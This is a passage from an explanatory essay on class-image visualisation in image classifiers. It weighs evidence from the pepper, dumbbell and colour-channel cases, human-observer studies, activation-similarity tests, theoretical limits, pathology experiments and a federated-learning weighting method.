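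Maximising the logit also does not select for distinctive features, as the overlap between hartebeests and impalas showed. Separate evidence is therefore needed to establish whether a class image is typical or distinctive of its class, or whether it shows what the network uses.

### Peppers, dumbbells and reordered colours

#### Bell peppers in pieces

Nguyen and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that a class image for "bell pepper" may contain several scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. Their examples come from four methods with different image priors: a penalty on extreme pixel values, as in L2, a blurring step, a total variation penalty, and a term that matches the colours of small patches to those of real photographs. The pictures don't show typical peppers, but the pieces may well be distinctive of peppers.

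Nguyen and colleagues consider two explanations. The network may have learned only local features that help identify peppers, such as shiny green skin. Or it may also respond to the shape of a whole pepper, but a search that changes pixels individually can raise the logit more easily by adding pieces of skin than by arranging them into a coherent object.

The L2 penalty can itself favour repetition. Suppose the logit adds up the responses of a pepper-skin detector at separate positions, and each response equals a times the norm of the fragment there. If n equal fragments have a combined norm of R, each has a norm of R/√n, and the logit is

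n × aR/√n = aR√n.

Nine faint fragments therefore give three times the logit of one strong fragment, for the same penalty. A detector that responds only above a threshold would limit this effect, because very faint fragments would add nothing to the logit. But whenever a logit sums local evidence, we should expect this objective to produce scattered pieces, even if the network also has detectors for whole peppers.

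Multifaceted feature visualisation produced whole peppers, which suggests that such shapes can activate the class too, although the average images it started from supplied part of the layout. Zhu and Cangelosi obtained repeated ladybirds from MobileNet with a different prior, which combined Fourier coefficients with random transformations. InceptionV3 produced more coherent pictures under the same prior. Both networks average each filter's output over positions before the last layer, so repeated features can raise the logit in either. The difference between their pictures is therefore some evidence that MobileNet relies more on local features, as Zhu and Cangelosi believe.

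#### Dumbbells with an arm attached

In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) generated pictures of dumbbells from one of their own networks, and the dumbbells had a muscular arm attached. The paper suggests that the training photographs may never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it, and that such pictures can help researchers find and correct mistakes of this kind.

Their search started from random noise, with a prior that made the image's statistics similar to those of natural images, for example by requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated. According to the 2019 survey, this work also used a statistical model of small patches from real photographs. Such a prior might encourage smooth, skin-like patches, but nothing in it links arms to dumbbells. That link must come from the classifier, so this case is stronger than one that depends on a generator trained on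 whole photographs.

If most of the training photographs include an arm, the picture is typical of them, though not of dumbbells on a shop shelf. It also suggests that arms raise the dumbbell logit, at least when a dumbbell is also present. It doesn't show how much the network depends on the arm when it classifies a photograph. Covering the arm in real photographs and measuring the change in the logit could show this, but Mordvintsev and colleagues report no such test, and they qualify their explanation with a "maybe".

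Nguyen and colleagues describe researchers who searched for images that would make a captioning network output a sentence about a bird sitting on a branch. The images showed branches and trees but no birds. To test whether the network needed to see a bird to mention one, the researchers edited the bird out of a real photograph that the network had captioned correctly. The new caption still mentioned a bird. In another case, they synthesised videos for a network that recognises activities. The frames appeared unrelated, which suggested that the network ignored their order. When they shuffled the frames of real videos, the network's top predictions remained similar.

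Both searches used a generator as the image prior, so what the synthetic images showed could have come from the generator. The tests on real photographs and videos provide stronger evidence, but the synthetic images suggested what to test.

#### Reordered colour channels

A third case in the survey is a software error that silently reorders the red, green and blue channels of every image before it reaches the network. Accuracy might not reveal the error, because the training and test images are reordered in the same way. To imitate it, Nguyen and colleagues trained CaffeNet on ImageNet photographs whose channels they had changed from red-green-blue to blue-red-green. The pictures they then generated had the reordered colours.

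The prior was again a generator trained to produce ImageNet pictures, so the unnatural colours in its output must have come from the classifier. The experimenters knew what they had changed, so this was a demonstration rather than a blind test. The survey does not report how often someone unaware of the error would notice it.

The L2 penalty should allow the same discovery. Swapping colour channels doesn't change the sum of squares, so if the network and its mean image use reordered channels, the best class image has reordered colours too. This works only when the programmer optimises the network's direct input. If the function being optimised includes the faulty conversion, the gradient passes back through it, the search compensates for the reordering, and the picture comes out in ordinary colours.

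Whether the error is noticeable also depends on the class. This reordering would turn a yellow lemon cyan, which looks wrong, but it would turn a red pepper green, which is a normal colour for a pepper. People can notice the error only if the picture is recognisable enough for them to know what colour the object should be.

### Tests with human observers

A person can find a picture convincing without being able to predict anything about the network from it. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether pictures help people make such predictions. They studied feature maps in Inception V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Each feature map holds one filter's responses at all positions.

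In each trial, participants saw reference pictures that activated a feature map very strongly or very weakly. Two new photographs appeared between these, and participants had to choose the one that also activated the feature map strongly. The references were either synthetic images, made with the method of *Feature Visualization*, or real photographs. A third condition had no references. After each answer, participants learned whether it was right.

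The first experiment had ten participants. The second had 23, and compared experts with lay people, and nine reference pictures with one. In both experiments, photographs were more helpful than synthetic images. On trials they answered correctly, participants were also more confident with photographs and responded about 3.7 seconds faster on average.

Zimmermann (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used a task that tests causal understanding more directly. If a synthetic image shows what activates a unit, people who have seen it should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph, such as a dog's head, will change the unit's response. The study ran a large crowdsourced experiment and also tested experts.

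| Task | With synthetic images | With photographs | With no references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the photograph that activates the unit (Borowski and colleagues, first experiment) | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| The same task with one reference picture (second experiment) | 65% | 73% | – |
| Predict the effect of covering part of a photograph (Zimmermann) | 68% | no substantial difference | 60% |

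Synthetic images helped in both tasks, but in the covering task they raised accuracy by only eight percentage points, and each accuracy figure had a margin of error of three to four points. Accuracy without any references was already above 50%, perhaps because people could guess that covering the main object would reduce the response.

Photographs also had an advantage in the task of Borowski and colleagues because the correct answer was itself a strongly activating photograph, so participants could match photographs with photographs. The test therefore doesn't show that photographs better explain what causes a response. The covering task is fairer in this respect. Photographs lose most of their advantage in that task, but synthetic images don't gain the advantage their supporters expected.

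Two other results from Borowski and colleagues limit the possible explanations. Experts did no better than lay people, so unfamiliarity with such pictures was probably not the problem. Participants also did only slightly better with feature maps that researchers had picked because they seemed easy to interpret, and the difference was not statistically significant.

#### What carries over to class images

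Both studies tested hidden units and a later method with stronger constraints against noise, not class images made under the L2 penalty. An L2 image usually has more high-frequency noise, so it probably wouldn't help people more than the images tested, but these results don't measure its accuracy.

A picture can give an observer the first clue to what a hidden unit responds to, but a class output already has a label. With the label alone, anyone can answer whether a photograph of a goose or a lemon has the higher goose logit. A useful test would need questions that can't be answered from the label, such as which of two goose photographs has the higher goose logit, or whether covering the neck or the water lowers it more. Participants should also do the task with only the word "goose", and with a set of the highest-scoring goose photographs. Unless they did better with the class image than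 in both of these conditions, they would have learned little from it about how the network classifies geese.

### Whether the network processes both kinds of picture alike

A class image could activate the goose output through different internal units from those that respond to real geese. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) by comparing Inception-V1's activations for photographs and for synthetic images of the same class. They optimised the synthetic images to activate units in the last layer, where each unit corresponds to one class, so their experiment is closer to the 2013 method than the studies with human observers are.

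For each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations produced by two images, which is high when the same units respond most strongly to both. They then rescaled the results so that 1 is the average similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the average between photographs of different classes. For example, if the average correlation were 0.5 between two cat photographs, 0.3 between a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph, and 0.32 between a cat photograph and a cat class image, the class image would score 0.1.

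Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, synthetic images scored close to 0, meaning that a photograph of a cat was about as similar to the synthetic cat as to photographs of flowers or pizza. The similarity increased in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same results. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the synthetic images do not explain how the network processes natural images.

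The low scores in the earliest layers are the least surprising. Two photographs of the same class may share few edges and textures, so the distance between 0 and 1 on the scale is probably small in these layers, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good picture could differ from photographs in such details. The low scores in the middle layers are more of a problem, because earlier work describes these layers as responding to parts of objects, and a picture that shows how the network recognises cats should activate many of the same units as a photograph of a cat. The increase in the last layers is weak evidence for the method, since the search is designed to activate the cat output and different internal activations can produce that output.

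In the goose example, the class image (1, 2, 5) fails this check because it activates mostly the fine pattern, while a photograph activates only the neck and the marking. If nearly all of a finished image's logit comes from features that photographs lack, the image correctly maximises the objective but provides little information about photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues tested images made with the constraints from *Feature Visualization*, not with the L2 penalty alone. L2 images contain more of the high-frequency patterns that photographs lack, so we might expect them to score no better, but the experiment still has to be done. It is fairly simple, requiring one class image, photographs of the class and of other classes, and a forward pass for each.

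Passing the check would not establish that an image is reliable, as Geirhos and colleagues stress. An image made with VITAL, for instance, could score well partly because VITAL matches internal activations directly, regardless of which matched features determine the label.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its synthetic images change completely while its classification of photographs hardly changes.

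### How much the best image can tell about a function

The theoretical part of *Don't trust your eyes* examines what a user could infer from a perfect search. Suppose a unit's response f(x) and every pixel value lie between 0 and 1. The search returns the images with the highest and lowest responses, along with those responses. The user must then predict f for a new image.

A user who knows only a network's highest and lowest responses can predict the midpoint for any new image and be wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of interpreting the maximising and minimising images can guarantee a smaller error. For any network, there is another with the same maximising and minimising images whose responses differ so much that the user's predictions must be badly wrong for at least one of the two. The user can't even be sure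 whether the response to a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Even with a single pixel x, two functions can both be lowest at x = 0 and highest at x = 1 but differ widely in between. For example, one function could rise slowly from 0 to 0.01 as x goes from 0 to 0.9, then steeply to 1. Another could rise steeply from 0 to 0.99 as x goes from 0 to 0.1, then slowly to 1. At x = 0.5, the first is below 0.01 and the second is above 0.99. A small ReLU network can compute either function.

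The result also covers networks that have been fitted to data in the usual way. It holds even for linear functions of two or more pixels. For example,

f = 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ and g = 0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂

both reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0). At (1, 0), f is 0.2 and g is 0.8.

The L2 penalty avoids this limit. With λ = 0.5 and no bounds on pixel values, f and g have different class images, (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). More generally, anyone who knows λ can recover the weights of a linear logit from its class image x* as w = 2λx*. They can then get the constant from the logit of x* and calculate the logit of any other image exactly. Bounds on pixel values lose this information because they push every pixel with a positive weight to the same maximum, however small the weight is.

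This advantage does not extend to deep networks. The stationary-point equation still gives the gradient at the finished image, as long as the logit is differentiable there. In a ReLU network, however, the gradient and the logit at that image determine the function only in the region where the same units are active as at that image. A photograph of a goose will usually lie in another region, where the gradient can differ. Another network could therefore produce the same logit as the original around the class image but a different logit for the photograph.

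The theorems describe the worst case, so they are compatible with the studies of human observers. Synthetic images raised accuracy from near 50% to 82% in the first task, so they carry some information about real networks. But Borowski and colleagues chose the two photographs from the extremes of the response, where prediction is easiest. The theorems imply that such success cannot guarantee a correct prediction for the next network or photograph.

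### The case for the method

The main argument for synthesis is that it separates the causes of a response from things that merely occur with them. *Feature Visualization* made this argument in 2017, before the tests described above, and Zhu and Cangelosi repeated it in 2025. The argument holds for the response to the synthetic image, apart from what the starting image and the prior contribute. It doesn't address whether the same causes operate in photographs, which the studies by Zimmermann and by Geirhos and colleagues cast doubt on.

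*Feature Visualization* also acknowledges that a single genuine picture can mislead by showing only one facet of what a unit responds to. The picture for one hidden unit had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then added a term to the objective that made several pictures differ from each other. Some of these had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so they concluded instead that the unit responded to fur texture. The real photographs that activated the unit broadly supported this, and included one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

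This procedure uses a picture to generate hypotheses, and critics of the method recommend much the same. Geirhos and colleagues write that feature visualisations are useful for exploration but should not be used as confirmation, and that researchers should always combine them with other methods, including dataset examples. The disagreement is mostly about whether an attractive picture is enough to show what a unit does.

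A strong prior could invent what the picture shows. Nguyen and colleagues reply that their generator could also draw unrealistic images, including blurry and cut-up ones. The reordered colours are an example. The generator therefore did not force every picture to look natural, but some details of a natural-looking picture may still have come from the generator rather than the classifier.

*Probing the Probes* cites the studies by Zimmermann and by Geirhos and colleagues, but still uses feature visualisation. It studies probes, which are linear classifiers that detect a concept such as "horse" from a network's internal activations. A probe can be highly accurate by detecting things that tend to appear with horses. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained probes on images that other probes had wrongly labelled as containing the concept. Although these training images contained no examples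 of the concept, the resulting probes averaged 74% accuracy on the intended concepts, compared with 81% for ordinary probes.

Accuracy cannot reliably expose this error, and a person who has trained a "horse" probe may assume that it detects horses. A synthetic picture that shows something else can give them reason to doubt this. The researchers also propose ways to measure how well a probe's responses match the concept, so their conclusions do not rest on the pictures alone. Their probes correspond to directions in a hidden layer, but a class output can have the same problem, as the dumbbell example suggests.

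### Class images in pathology

In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) applied activation maximisation to classifiers of stained tissue. They trained a linear layer on top of UNI, a vision transformer for pathology images, and kept UNI's weights fixed. One classifier distinguished nine types of colorectal tissue, and another eleven types of cancer.

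Gustav and colleagues maximised each class's logit over 8,192 updates, starting from a random image and adjusting Fourier coefficients to reduce high-frequency noise. They do not mention an L2 penalty. They report that raw logits gave the most coherent and recognisable pictures.

Four pathologists, one of them board-certified, labelled real tissue scans and class images, and could mark an image as uncertain. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if the pathologists always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. For the nine tissue types, kappa was 0.75 on scans and 0.31 on class images.

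The results varied considerably between classes. The pathologists often recognised fat from its large empty-looking cells, and lymphocytes from their densely packed small nuclei. Normal tissue and tumour tissue were also fairly easy to recognise. The pathologists had more trouble telling smooth muscle from the connective tissue around a tumour, both of which stain pink and contain elongated cells. Images of cancer classes were harder still. The colon, lung and prostate cancer images had similar gland-like structures, and pathologists labelled some breast cancer images as kidney cancer.

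Gustav and colleagues argue that the ambiguity largely reflects real similarity between tissues, since pathologists also agreed less about scans of the cancers. This is convincing for closely related cancers, but similarity can't explain the whole fall from 0.75 to 0.31 for tissue types, because the pathologists agreed on scans of the same classes. The class images must have lost or distorted some of the features the pathologists needed.

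These measurements of typicality show whether experts recognise the intended tissue, but not whether the classifier uses the features they recognise. The cancer classifier reached 86% accuracy on real images, so it could separate many cancers whose class images the pathologists confused. It may use differences that pathologists do not normally look for. If so, an unfamiliar class image could be an artefact or could show a real but unknown feature, and expert recognition can't distinguish the two. Gustav and colleagues therefore describe the images as exploratory summaries of learned patterns, not causal explanations of the classifier's decisions.

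### Using the score without the picture

The federated-learning method of Ukaye and colleagues, described earlier, uses the L2 objective from 2013 but discards the resulting image. A central server uses the final logits to set the weight of each participant's network when it combines them into one.

The server subtracts a baseline from each participant's final logit for a class and replaces negative results with zero. The baseline is the combined network's average final logit over all classes. The server then calculates each participant's share of the total for that class. If two participants reach goose logits of 12 and 6 and the baseline is 4, the remaining scores are 8 and 2, and the shares are 80% and 20%. A participant's weight depends on its average share over all classes, so a participant that supplies the only good examples of a rare class can still receive a large weight.

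In a CIFAR-10 test where some participants held classes that were rare elsewhere, the combined network reached 61.2% accuracy on the rare classes, compared with 44.7% for the best of four other weighting methods. When all participants had similar data, it was no more accurate than with equal weights (76.2% compared with 76.8%).

The scores also gave a rough estimate of which classes each participant held. In one strongly uneven division of CIFAR-10, the estimated distribution had a divergence of 0.145 from the true one, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.646 when assuming that each participant held all classes equally. The final logits therefore contain information about the training data, even though the pictures look abstract.

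For this purpose, an image only has to reach a logit comparable across participants. It does not have to be typical or distinctive, or resemble any feature the network uses to classify photographs. Ukaye and colleagues even consider the abstract images an advantage when the data are private, because they found no recognisable training examples in them.

Logits from different participants' networks are still hard to compare. If one participant doubled the weights and biases in its network's last layer, the network would classify every image as before, but the same search path would produce logits twice as high. Subtracting a baseline shared by all participants would not correct this, and the participant would receive a larger share of every class. Ukaye and colleagues acknowledge that badly calibrated networks can distort the scores, and assume that no participant is trying to corrupt the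 process.
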